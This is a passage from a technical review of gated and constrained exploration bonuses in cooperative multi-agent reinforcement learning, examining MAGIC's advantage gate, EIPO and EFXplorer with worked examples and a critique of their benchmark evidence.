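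Normalisation lets the same gate work in tasks with large or small rewards, because it measures each surprise relative to recent ones. However, it can magnify meaningless fluctuations in the critic when a team has yet to find any reward. The bonus isn't adjusted for reward size, so its maximum is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 per step in every task, which is negligible next to a task reward of 10 but could overwhelm one of 0.01. Yu and colleagues use this maximum to derive a condition under which the bonus doesn't change the best policy.

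### Why gating a bonus can help learning

A result from Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, helps to explain what a gate can achieve. They consider a single agent whose policy changes by a small amount ε. Adding a bonus f with weight β changes the expected task return by approximately

(εβ / (1 − γ)) · E[f(s, a) · A(s, a)]

where A is the true task advantage and E is the average over the states and actions that occur under the current policy. A bonus therefore helps if it tends to be larger for actions that are better for the task.

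Suppose an agent has two equally likely actions with normalised advantages of +1 and −1, and both have an influence score of 1. Without a gate, the average of f · A is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the bonus neither helps nor hurts. With MAGIC's gate, the bonuses become 0.73 and 0.27, and the average is (0.73 − 0.27)/2 = +0.23, so the bonus now favours the better action.

The gate works less well when harmful actions have larger effects. If the bad action has a score of 5, the average without a gate is (1 − 5)/2 = −2. With the gate, it is (0.73 − 1.34)/2, or about −0.31. The gated bonus does much less damage but still favours the wrong action.

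This argument describes one small, idealised update by one agent that knows its true task advantage. In a team, the critic has to estimate the advantage, and all the agents' policies change at once.

### A soft gate or a hard threshold?

MAGIC's gate is soft because it changes gradually. A hard gate would give the full bonus when the advantage is above some threshold and nothing when it is below. The temperature covers the range between a hard threshold and almost no gating:

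| Normalised advantage | τ = 0.25 | τ = 1 | τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.0003 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

A hard gate is useful because it can completely remove the bonus from harmful steps. *ExTra* (2026), a method for training language models, gives a novelty bonus only to correct answers. A hard gate makes sense there because the training program can check whether an answer is correct.

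Even then, the gate can prevent learning early in training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, recommends giving rewards for intermediate steps only when the whole task succeeds, but warns against doing this from the start. If every attempt fails, the gate blocks all the intermediate rewards and the model has nothing to learn from.

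Advantage gates can also fail because the critic is wrong. Suppose the true normalised advantage is +0.1 but the estimate is −0.1. A hard gate with a threshold of zero removes the whole bonus, while MAGIC's gate only drops from 0.525 to 0.475. Pham and colleagues describe the same weakness in self-imitation learning, where an agent repeats a past action only if its return was higher than the critic's estimate. This test fails whenever the return lies between the critic's estimate and the true value.

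Pham and colleagues also use a hard gate, but theirs depends on a pattern across many steps rather than on each step separately. Their method gives a single agent a bonus for actions that were common in its best episodes. The gate tracks whether this bonus tends to coincide with a positive task advantage, and turns the entire bonus on or off accordingly.

On ten Atari games, the median score relative to human players was 142.7% for the backbone, 146.6% with the ungated bonus and 160.1% with the gated bonus, averaged over three training runs. The gated version clearly beat the backbone in two runs and fell slightly behind in the third. In a small artificial task, corrupting 75% of the ranking that identifies the best episodes reduced the success rate to 5% without the gate. With the gate, the success rate stayed at 85%, about the same as with no bonus.

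The gate can also make mistakes. In a simulated cyber-defence task, the bonus helped against one type of attacker, but the gate removed this benefit because the bonus's estimated relationship with the task advantage was too close to zero.

PPO creates a subtler problem because it often rescales advantages to a standard spread before each update. Adding a bonus changes the spread, which changes how strongly the task reward affects the update. When Pham and colleagues rescaled the advantages with and without the bonus separately, their gate's test correctly predicted whether the bonus would help in only 50.4% of 800 random problems, which is about chance. In another experiment, using the same scale for both raised the agreement between prediction and outcome from 51.2% to 88.0%.

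Another option is to limit the bonus so that it can't make a negative advantage positive. Two methods for training language models do this by adjusting the advantage directly. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) caps the exploration term at a fixed fraction of the advantage's size. With a fraction of one half, an advantage of −1.45 could rise no higher than −0.725. *Mosaic* (2026) allows its extra term to shrink an advantage to zero but not to reverse its sign. MAGIC has no such limit, so even a small bonus can make a slightly negative advantage positive. However, a cap based on the advantage allows no bonus when the task advantage is zero, and a team that has not yet found any reward may need one.

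### Should the bonus ever be negative?

Some methods weight influence by its value and let harmful influence count against the agent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, call their version EDTI. For two agents, one part of agent 1's bonus depends on how it changed agent 2's chance of reaching the state it reached:

γ · [1 − p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s, a)] · V₂(s′)

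The probability in the denominator takes into account what agent 1 did, while the one in the numerator ignores agent 1. V₂(s′) is the value of the new situation to agent 2. If agent 1 raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the bracket is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and agent 1 receives three quarters of the discounted value. If it lowered the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the bracket is 1 − 4 = −3, and agent 1 receives a penalty when the value is positive. Another part of the bonus accounts for changes in agent 2's immediate reward.

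Unlike MAGIC, EDTI includes exploration bonuses in its value function, so agents can help each other explore before any of them has found a task reward. Wang and colleagues argue that as the curiosity bonuses fade, the method increasingly favours interactions that lead to task reward. This argument may not apply to an influence bonus like MAGIC's, which need not fade.

*PIMAEX* (2025) includes a simpler form of the idea, which multiplies an agent's influence on a teammate by the teammate's reward, so the agent shares in both good and bad results. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, combines an agent's influence on another agent's action with the value of that action to the team.

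A negative bonus can discourage interference directly, but it could also punish an agent for helping if the value estimate is poor. With MAGIC, a poor estimate can only make a positive bonus too large or too small.

The sign of a surprise matters even more when the surprise is the bonus. *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL* (2019) rewards an agent for reaching situations where its reward predictions are wrong in either direction, so an unexpectedly bad result is as attractive as an unexpectedly good one. The paper suggests using the sign of the error to steer agents away from results that are worse than expected.

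### One gate for the team or one for each agent?

Because MAGIC's gate applies to the whole team, an agent can receive a large bonus for a harmful action if its teammates do well at the same moment. Yu and colleagues also tested a gate for each agent, using a critic Q_ext that estimates the task return from both the state and the team's joint action:

A_i^Q = Q_ext(s, a) − (1/K) Σ_k Q_ext(s, (a_iᵏ, a_−i))

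The first term is the estimate for the actions the team took. The second is the average estimate over K alternative actions for agent i, with the other agents' actions, a_−i, held fixed. The algorithm normalises the difference and passes it through the same sigmoid, which gives agent i its own gate.

Suppose the critic assigns the joint action a value of 10. Replacing the action of the predator that made the catch lowers the average value to 7, so that predator's advantage is +3. Replacing the action of a predator that got in the way raises the average value to 11, so that predator's advantage is −1. Separate gates can distinguish between the two predators, which a shared gate would treat alike.

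The formula resembles the advantage in the earlier algorithm COMA. As *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) explains, COMA compares an agent's action with the average over the actions its own policy might have taken, while the other agents' actions stay fixed. MAGIC compares the agent's action with random alternatives instead. A competent agent usually does better than random, so most of its advantages will be positive, but subtracting the running mean corrects for this on average.

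The argument for a shared gate is that its critic, V_ext, is easier to learn because it needs only one estimate for each state. Q_ext needs an estimate for each joint action in a state, and five agents with five actions each have 3,125 joint actions. The team may never have tried many of the replacement combinations, so Q_ext's estimates for them can be unreliable.

A shared gate can also discourage agents from blocking teammates. Blocking tends to lower the team's advantage, so over many episodes the gate will usually be smaller when an agent blocks. This effect takes longer to appear in a large team, where each agent has less influence on the team's advantage. Yu and colleagues compared the gates on two tasks, and the shared gate had the higher average score in both.

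Oh and colleagues also give each agent its own bonus weight, but they base it on how noisy the bonus is, not on whether the agent's action helped the team.

### One step or several?

MAGIC's score covers effects up to three steps ahead, but its gate covers only one step. When a predator steps aside to let a teammate through, the score can reflect the effect on the teammate's later position. However, the gate opens wider than average only if the critic already assigns the new arrangement a higher task value. Otherwise, the agent receives about half the bonus or less, even if the move leads to a catch three steps later.

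A longer advantage would take the catch into account. The usual formula, which Pham and colleagues use in their backbone, is generalised advantage estimation:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Each δ is a one-step advantage. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later steps count. Suppose stepping aside has a one-step advantage of −0.2, the next two steps have 0, and the catch has +2. With γ and λ both at 0.95, the longer advantage of stepping aside is −0.2 + 0.735 × 2 = +1.27. If the running mean is zero, a one-step gate is below one half, while a gate based on the longer advantage is above it.

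The critic can eventually learn that stepping aside leads to catches, and a one-step gate will then respond at the right moment. But by then, the team may already have learned much of what the bonus was meant to encourage.

A longer advantage also includes later events that have nothing to do with the action. If a teammate makes an unrelated mistake two steps after the predator moves aside, the gate could shrink the bonus for a helpful move. Yu and colleagues use the one-step version with both backbones and do not compare it with a longer one. The one-step version is simpler for MADDPG, which learns from individual steps sampled from stored experience. A longer advantage would also need the steps that followed, which the team may have taken under policies it no longer uses.

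## Does the gate itself improve results?

To test the gate, Yu and colleagues trained some teams with the full method and others with an ungated bonus, keeping the three-step influence score, the bonus weight and the training budget the same. They ran each version with five random seeds. The baseline was the backbone without any bonus, which was MADDPG on predator-prey and MAPPO on three StarCraft maps (corridor, 5m_vs_6m and MMM2, a battle between mixed armies).

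| Version | Predator-prey: return | Three SMAC maps: average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone alone | 34.1 | 75.6% |
| Ungated influence bonus | 47.3 | 84.4% |
| Gated influence bonus | 57.6 | 88.8% |

The gate improves results, but by less than the bonus does. On predator-prey, the ungated bonus raises the return by 13.2 and the gate adds another 10.3. On the SMAC maps, the bonus adds 8.8 percentage points and the gate adds 4.4.

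The predator-prey result is very unlikely to be chance, because the standard deviation between runs was below 1 for all three versions. The SMAC result is less certain. Yu and colleagues have produced two write-ups of MAGIC, one using distances between predicted futures and the other using conditional mutual information. The second gives results for each map, and the gate adds 5.9 points on corridor, 5.8 on 5m_vs_6m and 3.5 on MMM2. Judging by the standard deviations, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 1 to 11 points on the first two maps and from about −1 to 8 on MMM2. The gate probably helped on the first two, but the MMM2 difference could be chance.

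Having a gate mattered more than which kind it was. On predator-prey, the team scored 57.6 with a shared gate and 55.9 with a separate gate for each agent. On corridor, it won 83.4% of games with the shared gate and 80.5% with separate gates, a difference smaller than the standard deviation across the shared gate's runs (3.2 points). Both gates clearly beat the ungated bonus on predator-prey even though they use different critics, so the benefit does not depend on one critic. However, both gates also shrink the bonus, so the improvement could come from either the task information or the smaller bonus.

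### The gate did little for a one-step score

The gate's effect also seems to depend on how many steps ahead the influence score measures. Yu and colleagues tested a one-step score only with the gate. SCIC is a reasonable substitute for the ungated score, since the mutual-information version of MAGIC reduces to the same kind of signal when it measures influence one step ahead without a gate. The table uses the results from that version. The first row gives returns and the others give win rates.

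| Task | One step, no gate (SCIC) | One step, gate | Three steps, no gate | Three steps, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.3 | 57.6 |
| Corridor | 72.6 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 83.4 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 91.8 | 92.4 | 89.8 | 95.6 |
| MMM2 | 80.3 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 87.3 |

On predator-prey, adding a gate to the one-step score changes almost nothing. Looking further ahead without a gate adds only 1.9, while doing both adds 12.2. A separate experiment on the same task gives a lower score for the gated one-step version, 41.8. On the SMAC maps, the gate adds 0.5 to 1.8 points to the one-step score, well within the variation between runs.

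One possible explanation is that a longer horizon captures more harmful effects along with the helpful ones. Without a gate, a three-step bonus would then reward more interference, so adding a gate would filter out more. The results on 5m_vs_6m fit this explanation, since the longer horizon helps there only with a gate, but the differences are small.

Another explanation is that Du and colleagues had already tuned SCIC's weight for an ungated bonus. If Yu and colleagues used that weight for SCIC, but ran ungated MAGIC with a weight that suited the gated version, the gate would appear to help only in MAGIC. The two weights can't be compared directly because the methods scale their influence scores differently.

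### The gate limits some kinds of damage

Yu and colleagues also ran a noise test. At the highest noise level, the backbone scored 21.4 with no bonus, 14.2 with the ungated bonus and 22.8 with the gated bonus. The gate therefore removed the 7.2-point loss caused by the ungated bonus, but the gated team finished only 1.4 points above the backbone alone.

A smaller bonus might have provided some of this protection without using any information about the task. If the damage were proportional to the size of the bonus, halving the ungated bonus would have raised the score from 14.2 to 17.8, roughly halfway to the backbone's score. But damage is not always proportional, as the sharp drop at higher weights on SMAX-27m showed.

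The gate protects the team less well when the influence score is unreliable. Yu and colleagues added noise to the model that predicts the agents' futures. On 5m_vs_6m, the gated team's win rate fell from 95.6% with no added noise to 94.2%, 91.5% and 82.4% as the noise increased. The backbone alone wins about 90% of the time on this map, so at the highest noise level the team would have done better without the bonus.

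Predicting too far ahead has a similar effect. The gated team won an average of 88.8% of its games on the three SMAC maps with a horizon of three steps, 74.7% with eight and 68.2% with ten. The last two figures are below the backbone's 75.6%. The influence score is unreliable that far ahead, but the gate doesn't check it, so agents received rewards that had little to do with what their actions caused.

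These failures are also evidence that the gate does not improve learning just by repeating task feedback. The gated bonus is larger after steps that went well for the task, so it repeats some of that feedback even if the influence score is uninformative. If this were enough, the gated team should have beaten the backbone even at a horizon of ten, but it did worse. A noisy influence score may still have hidden a small benefit.

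### Was the ungated bonus simply too large?

The main weakness of the gate experiment is that switching off the gate without changing the bonus weight also roughly doubles the bonus. This holds even when successes are rare. Suppose 5% of steps result in a catch and the other 95% are all alike. After normalisation, the advantage is about +4.4 for a catch and −0.23 for any other step. The gate is therefore 0.99 for a catch and 0.44 otherwise, and averages 0.47.

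Yu and colleagues do not report an ungated run at half the weight. They also do not vary the bonus weight or the gate's temperature in any other experiment, so their results do not show how an ungated bonus performs at its best setting.

The difference in bonus size could plausibly matter. With a weight of 0.05 and scores capped at 5, an ungated agent can collect up to 6.25 in bonus over a 25-step episode. The ungated team's return is 10.3 below the gated team's, or about 2 points for each of the five predators. An agent that lowers the team's return by 2 points still gains overall if it collects more than 2 in bonus, about a third of the ungated maximum. If the bonus were halved, the same behaviour would have to earn about two thirds of the new maximum. Five agents could each gain this way while together lowering the team's return by 10.

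However, a smaller ungated bonus might do worse. The ungated bonus raised the predator-prey return from 34.1 to 47.3, and halving the bonus might lose some of that gain. The published comparison would then understate the gate's contribution.

The order of the calculations matters too. In the distance version of MAGIC, the algorithm scales the influence score first and then applies the gate, so removing the gate does enlarge the bonus. The appendix of the mutual-information version describes a further step after gating:

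r̃ = (r_int − μ_B) / σ_B

Here r_int is the gated and weighted bonus, and μ_B and σ_B are its mean and standard deviation over a training batch. The algorithm then limits the size of the result. The normalization would cancel any constant factor, including the bonus weight. For example, halving every bonus would also halve the mean and standard deviation, leaving the result unchanged. Removing the gate would therefore leave the overall size of the bonus about the same, and the objection would largely disappear. Normalization would also turn any bonus below the batch average into a penalty, so the gate could lead to a penalty instead of only withholding a reward.

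It is unclear which procedure produced the results. The two versions describe different influence scores and scaling, yet both report a return of 57.6 on predator-prey and a win rate of 83.4% on corridor. Different estimators would be unlikely to give identical scores to the first decimal place. Publishing the training code and the results of each run would show which procedure was used.

### Experiments that would isolate the gate

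The simplest test would replace the gate with a constant. A constant of 0.5 is close to the right value, but it ignores any link between the gate and the influence score. Suppose half the steps have a gate of 0.73 and a score of 1, and the other half have a gate of 0.27 and a score of 3. The average score is 2 before gating and (0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 3)/2 = 0.77 after. A constant of 0.385 would match this gated average, while a constant of 0.5 would give agents 30% more bonus than the gate does. In the fairest comparison, the constant would therefore be chosen to match the average gated bonus measured during training.

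If the team still scored about 47 on predator-prey with a matched constant, the size of the bonus could not explain the published gap. A score of about 57 would mean the gate had helped only by making the bonus smaller. A score halfway between would suggest that the smaller bonus and the gate itself both matter.

A shuffled gate would provide a stricter test. After calculating the gates for a batch of steps, the algorithm would randomly reassign them among those steps. The bonus would vary as much as before but would no longer depend on how well each step went. Shuffling within each batch would also preserve any gradual change in the average gate over training. This matters because a bonus that shrinks during training could help even without information about individual steps.

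Shuffling the gates only within each episode still leaves successful episodes with larger gates and unsuccessful ones with smaller gates. If this version did as well as the original, gates would not need to be matched to individual steps, and a rule based on whole episodes might be enough.

A third experiment would compare the best ungated bonus with the best gated one. It could try weights of 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 for each, choose the best weights using one set of random seeds, and measure the final scores using another. This is the most useful comparison for someone choosing a method, because an ungated bonus with the right weight would be simpler and would not need a second critic. Both versions need tuning because 0.05 might not be the best weight for either.

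Another useful test would be to keep the gate but replace the influence score with a constant. Every agent would then receive the same bonus, which would be larger after better steps. The bonus would contain no information about influence, so any improvement over the backbone would have to come from repeating the task feedback.

None of these experiments would show whether the gate helps a team find a reward it has never received. That requires tasks with sparse rewards, which the gate experiments may not have used. SMAC rewards damage and kills as well as victory. The mutual-information version of the paper describes a predator-prey reward that penalizes distance from the prey at every step, so a team that has never made a catch would still get a better reward for moving closer.

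The nearest evidence comes from an experiment that delays the reward on corridor:

| Delay in steps | Backbone | Gated, one-step score | Gated, three-step score | Gated, eight-step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.2% | 73.1% | 83.4% | 68.4% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 64.2% | 78.5% | 70.1% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 55.4% | 68.2% | 76.4% |
| 6 | 24.1% | 45.1% | 55.3% | 71.5% |

The gated bonus is more useful when rewards arrive late. With the three-step score, its lead over the backbone grows from 15.2 points with no delay to 31.2 points with a delay of six steps. With a delay of 12 steps, the backbone wins 12.4% of its games and the best gated version, which looks eight steps ahead, wins 39.5%. These results are encouraging because the gate reacts to single steps, so one might expect a delay to make it much less useful. But the experiment had no ungated version, so the influence bonus might have produced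 the whole gain, and the gate might even have reduced it. A delayed reward is also easier to learn from than one the team almost never reaches.

Five runs per version should be enough on predator-prey, where the gap is more than ten times the standard deviation. On the SMAC maps, the standard deviation is about 3.5 points. Detecting a difference of 4.4 points on one map at the usual 5% level, with an 80% chance of success, would take about ten runs per version. Detecting half that difference would take about 40. The constant-gate test on predator-prey would therefore be informative with few runs.

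### How strong is the benchmark evidence?

MAGIC beats SCIC on every task that Yu and colleagues report. On the three MPE tasks, it scores 57.6 against SCIC's 45.4 on predator-prey, −18.8 against −22.8 on cooperative navigation and −0.7 against −1.1 on the mixed task. Across five SMAC maps and one SMACv2 battle, its average win rate is 86.0%, compared with 78.1% for SCIC and 73.3% for MAPPO. The lead over SCIC ranges from 2.6 points on 3s5z, where both methods win almost every game, to 14.1 points on the SMACv2 battle. In a larger, ten-agent version of predator-prey, MAGIC scores 51.2 and SCIC scores 34.9.

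The paper reports an average improvement of 26.9% on the MPE tasks. This figure is not very meaningful, because a percentage improvement depends heavily on how close the original score is to zero. The mixed task, for example, counts as a 36.4% improvement even though the scores differ by only 0.4. These comparisons also can't measure the effect of the gate alone, since MAGIC changes the influence score too.

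Some of the baselines look weak. In the results from Yu and colleagues, QMIX wins 48.2% of its games on corridor. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a median win rate of 100% for QMIX on the same map, after standardising implementation details that differed between earlier studies. MAPPO, the backbone for MAGIC, may be weak too. It wins only 54.8% of its corridor games in the main comparison, whereas *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) found that it performed strongly on the vast majority of SMAC maps. *SMACv2* also describes existing methods of both kinds as strong on all the original maps.

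Yu and colleagues trained every method for 10 million steps on these maps without tuning the settings for each map. This treats the methods equally, but a bonus or gate that helps a poorly tuned backbone may add nothing to a well-tuned one. A team that already wins every game can't improve its win rate, although a gate could still help it learn faster.

In the mutual-information version of the paper, the MAPPO baseline's win rate on corridor also varies, from 54.8% in the main comparison to 68.2% in the experiment that removes parts of MAGIC. This 13.4-point difference is more than twice the gate's apparent effect on that map. In the distance version, the backbone's three-map average matches the main comparison.

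Such inconsistencies are common in this field. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub et al., 2022) examined 75 papers on cooperative learning published between 2016 and 2022. Reported scores for QMIX on MMM2 differed even between papers that used the same version of the environment and the same amount of training. A third of the papers gave no proper estimate of uncertainty. About 40% of those from 2021 had no ablation study, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes.

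Gorsane and colleagues propose a standard procedure for future studies, with ten independent training runs, 95% confidence intervals, and 20 million training steps for methods such as MAPPO that learn only from fresh experience. They also recommend that researchers tune all baselines with the same computing budget, include ablations, and publish their code and raw results. The MAGIC experiments meet some of these standards. They cover more than one family of environments, include ablations, and test the SMAC teams on 32 games every 10,000 steps, as the procedure recommends. But they use half the recommended number of runs and, on SMAC, half the recommended training steps, and the results are given with standard deviations instead of confidence intervals.

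The choice of maps can also change a conclusion. In the original SMAC results, QMIX clearly beat an older method, VDN, across 14 maps. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed those results and showed that selecting just six of the maps (two easy, two medium and two hard) could make the difference in final performance disappear and make VDN appear to learn faster. Yu and colleagues tested removing the gate on only three SMAC maps, so the average gain of 4.4 points might not hold across the full set.

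There appears to be no independent replication of MAGIC so far, and no later paper that uses it as a baseline.

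## Can a team explore on condition that task performance does not fall?

MAGIC's gate judges each step against other recent steps, so it can stay about half open while the team's return gradually declines. A constraint deals with this problem more directly. It sets a floor on task return, and the agents explore as much as they can without falling below it:

maximise I(π) subject to E(π) ≥ E(π_ref)

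As before, I is the intrinsic return of a policy π and E is its task return. The reference policy, π_ref, sets the floor.

In the package example, direct delivery had a task return of 10 and an intrinsic return of 20, the winding route had 7 and 50, and roaming had 0 and 90. With a floor of 10 on task return, only direct delivery is allowed. With a floor of 7, the agents take the winding route because it has a higher intrinsic return than direct delivery. With a floor of 0, they roam. The designer no longer has to choose a bonus weight, but the outcome now depends on the floor. In a real task, nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so each method needs a substitute for it.

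### Turning the floor into a weight

The standard way to solve such a problem is to add a Lagrange multiplier, α, which puts a price on falling below the floor:

maximise I(π) + α [E(π) − E(π_ref)]

The algorithm raises α while the task return is below the floor and lowers it while the return is above. Dividing the expression by α gives the usual sum of task return and bonus with β = 1/α, so the method in effect adjusts the bonus weight automatically. With a floor of 10, direct delivery scores higher once α exceeds 10, which is the same threshold as before, β = 0.1. *CIM* (2022) uses a multiplier of this kind to train single agents on sparse-reward control tasks.

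Multipliers can be unstable. Suppose the floor is 8. The agents roam while α is below about 5.7 and take the winding route while it is between 5.7 and 10. Both plans return less than 8, so α rises. Once α passes 10, they switch to direct delivery, which returns 10, so α falls again. Delivering directly a third of the time and taking the winding route otherwise would meet the floor exactly, but the algorithm may keep switching between these two plans. Slow adaptation makes this worse, because α keeps rising while the policy is still adjusting to its previous value.

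Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe this kind of oscillation and overshoot in safe reinforcement learning, where the constraint limits harm. They dampen it by making the multiplier respond to the violation's current size and rate of change, as well as its accumulated total. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls instability a widely recognised problem, even with a single multiplier. Another precaution is to bound the weights, as in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), which looks for varied policies that all do nearly as well at the task. It gives the task advantage a weight between 0 and 1 and the diversity advantage the remainder.

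### EIPO: a floor set by a second policy

The best-known use of a constraint on exploration bonuses is Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization, or EIPO, a single-agent method from Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. EIPO still maximises the sum of task reward and bonus, but adds an "extrinsic optimality constraint". The policy that maximises the sum must earn as much task return as the best policy for the task alone:

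maximise E(π_mix) + I(π_mix) subject to E(π_mix) = max E(π_task)

Here I already includes a fixed bonus weight. Since the best task return is unknown, EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses its current return as an estimate. The mixed policy learns from the reward

(1 + α) r_ext + r_int

With α = 0 this is the ordinary sum, and with α = 4 the bonus counts for a fifth as much relative to the task reward. EIPO starts with α = 0.5, raises it when the mixed policy earns less task return than the task-only policy, and lowers it when the mixed policy earns more.

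The two policies take turns collecting experience:

1. The task-only policy plays, and the algorithm uses its experience to improve the mixed policy.
2. When the mixed policy stops improving on the combined objective, the algorithm updates α and swaps the roles.
3. The mixed policy plays, and the algorithm uses its experience to improve the task-only policy.
4. When this stops helping, the roles swap back.

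If the mixed policy discovers a new source of task reward, the task-only policy can also learn from that experience, which raises the task performance that the mixed policy must match. Training one policy on another's experience works well only if the two behave similarly, so EIPO limits how much an update can gain by making them behave less alike. Chen and colleagues found that swapping at every iteration hurt performance, probably because neither policy trained for long enough.

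The first test of EIPO used a small map with a goal at the top, where the agent earns a reward of 1 per step. In a corridor at the bottom, objects appear in new random places every episode and keep producing an RND bonus. An agent trained with plain RND lingered in the corridor and did worse than one with no bonus. The EIPO agent did best. Its α fell for roughly the first half-million steps, levelled off as the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps, so the bonus mattered most before the agent had learned to collect the reward.

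### EIPO on Atari

Chen and colleagues then compared EIPO with other methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They measured the probability that a random run of one method outscores a random run of another on the same game, counting a tie as half. RND outscored PPO trained on task reward alone with probability 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so the bonus helped about as often as it hurt. EIPO, using the same bonus, outscored PPO with probability 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67). It also outscored a version of RND whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule, with probability 0.59.

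These probabilities do not measure the size of the gains. EIPO also rescales the task reward by its running variation, and part of the improvement came from this rescaling rather than from the constraint. On *James Bond*, PPO averaged 13,416 points, RND 3,972 and EIPO 15,352, but RND with the rescaling alone scored 13,474, about the same as PPO. Across all the games, though, rescaled RND did only slightly better against PPO than the original RND did, so the constraint probably accounts for much of EIPO's overall advantage. A rival method that kept two policies similar without imposing the constraint did no better than rescaled RND.

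A constraint that protects easy games might prevent exploration on hard ones. To check this, the researchers looked at the 30 games where RND had beaten PPO. They scaled the scores so that a random policy scores 0 and PPO scores 1:

| Method | Mean | 95% interval | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 385 | 86 to 757 | 1.22 | 1.17 to 1.26 |
| RND, rescaled task reward | 427 | 87 to 852 | 1.05 | 1.02 to 1.14 |
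| EIPO | 436 | 109 to 875 | 1.13 | 1.06 to 1.23 |

EIPO has a higher mean than rescaled RND, but the difference is well within the confidence interval. The means are large because of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where PPO scored 0.2 points and these two methods scored about 2,500. The medians are more informative, and the original RND has the highest median. However, the comparison favours the original RND because the researchers selected games on which it had done well. EIPO seems to keep much of the benefit of exploration on these games, but there is little sign that it increases that benefit.

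EIPO also has settings to choose, including the starting value of α and the speed at which it changes. Chen and colleagues used the same values for every Atari game, which avoided a lot of tuning, since the bonus weight that made the two rewards about equal in size ranged from 5 on *Venture* to 388 on *Enduro*. But when they replaced RND with another curiosity bonus and kept the same settings, the gains were less consistent. On *Enduro*, EIPO could not switch off the harmful bonus completely, probably because a finite α in the formula only makes the bonus smaller relative to the task reward.

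A floor also helps little if the reference policy is poor. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) tested EIPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, replacing exploration bonuses with heuristic rewards, which engineers write to guide a robot towards success. EIPO beat training on task reward alone but not training on heuristic reward alone. In many of these tasks the robot earns task reward only by succeeding, so a policy trained on task reward alone may learn very little and set a floor that almost any behaviour can meet. The same could happen to a team with sparse rewards.

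Lee and colleagues replaced EIPO's task-only reference policy with the heuristic-only policy. Their method had a 62% probability of beating heuristic-only training, and it performed worse when they restored the task-only reference. This change suits carefully written heuristics better than exploration bonuses, because an agent trained only to seek novelty may perform very poorly at the task.

### EFXplorer: a floor at the team's current level

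EFXplorer extends the idea to teams. Son and colleagues maximise the agents' total intrinsic return, on condition that the team's task return does not fall below that of a reference policy, such as the team's own policy from the previous update. This avoids training a separate team on the task alone.

They also replace the multiplier with a target, using what optimisation theory calls the epigraph form. Each agent i has a target z_i for its intrinsic return. For given targets, the algorithm tries to increase the smaller of two margins:

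min { E(π) − E(π_ref), I_i(π) − z_i }

The algorithm then raises the targets as far as it can without making either margin negative. In the package example with a floor of 7, the winding route exactly meets a target of 50. No plan meets a target of 60, because the winding route falls 10 short on the bonus and roaming falls 7 short on the task. The highest attainable target is therefore 50, and the algorithm finds it without weighing one return against the other.

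Son and colleagues call z_i the agent's exploration budget. The name is slightly misleading, because an agent is supposed to reach this amount rather than stay under it. As an agent collects bonuses during an episode, its remaining budget changes according to

z_{t+1} = (z_t − r_int) / γ

An agent with a budget of 3 that earns a bonus of 0.5 has 2.5 left. Later bonuses count for less, so the remainder is divided by γ = 0.99, which gives about 2.53. The agent's intrinsic surplus is the bonus it can expect from this step onwards minus its remaining budget. A positive surplus means the agent is on course to exceed its target.

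### Which signal does each step follow?

At each step, EFXplorer compares the team's extrinsic (task) advantage with each agent's intrinsic surplus. An agent learns from the task advantage unless its surplus is smaller. In that case, it learns from its intrinsic advantage, which is how much more bonus the step brought than a separate intrinsic critic predicted. The task advantage is the same for the whole team, but each agent has its own surplus, so teammates can learn from different signals at the same step.

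Suppose a predator has a remaining budget of 2 in each of the following situations:

| What happened | Task advantage | Expected bonus | Surplus | Intrinsic advantage | Agent learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators cut off an escape route | +1.4 | 3.0 | +1.0 | +0.4 | Bonus, +0.4 |
| Predators block each other | −1.45 | 3.0 | +1.0 | +0.4 | Task, −1.45 |
| A predator drifts slightly off course | −0.1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 | Bonus, +0.3 |
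| The prey slips past | −2.2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 | Task, −2.2 |

The rule works as intended when the predators block each other. With a fixed weight, a large enough bonus could outweigh the harm, but under this rule the agent learns only from the task.

The third row is more troubling. The step hurt the task, but −0.5 is smaller than −0.1, so the agent follows the intrinsic signal and becomes more likely to drift off course again. EFXplorer does not use the task advantage on this step, whereas MAGIC would have kept the task reward in the sum. An agent that is far behind its exploration target can therefore learn from the bonus even when the task is going badly.

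The opposite mistake, discouraging an action that helps the team, is also possible. Suppose the intrinsic critic in the first row had expected a bonus of 3.4 instead of 2.6. The surplus would still be +1.0, and the agent would still learn from the bonus, but its intrinsic advantage would be −0.4. The agent would therefore become less likely to cut off the escape route.

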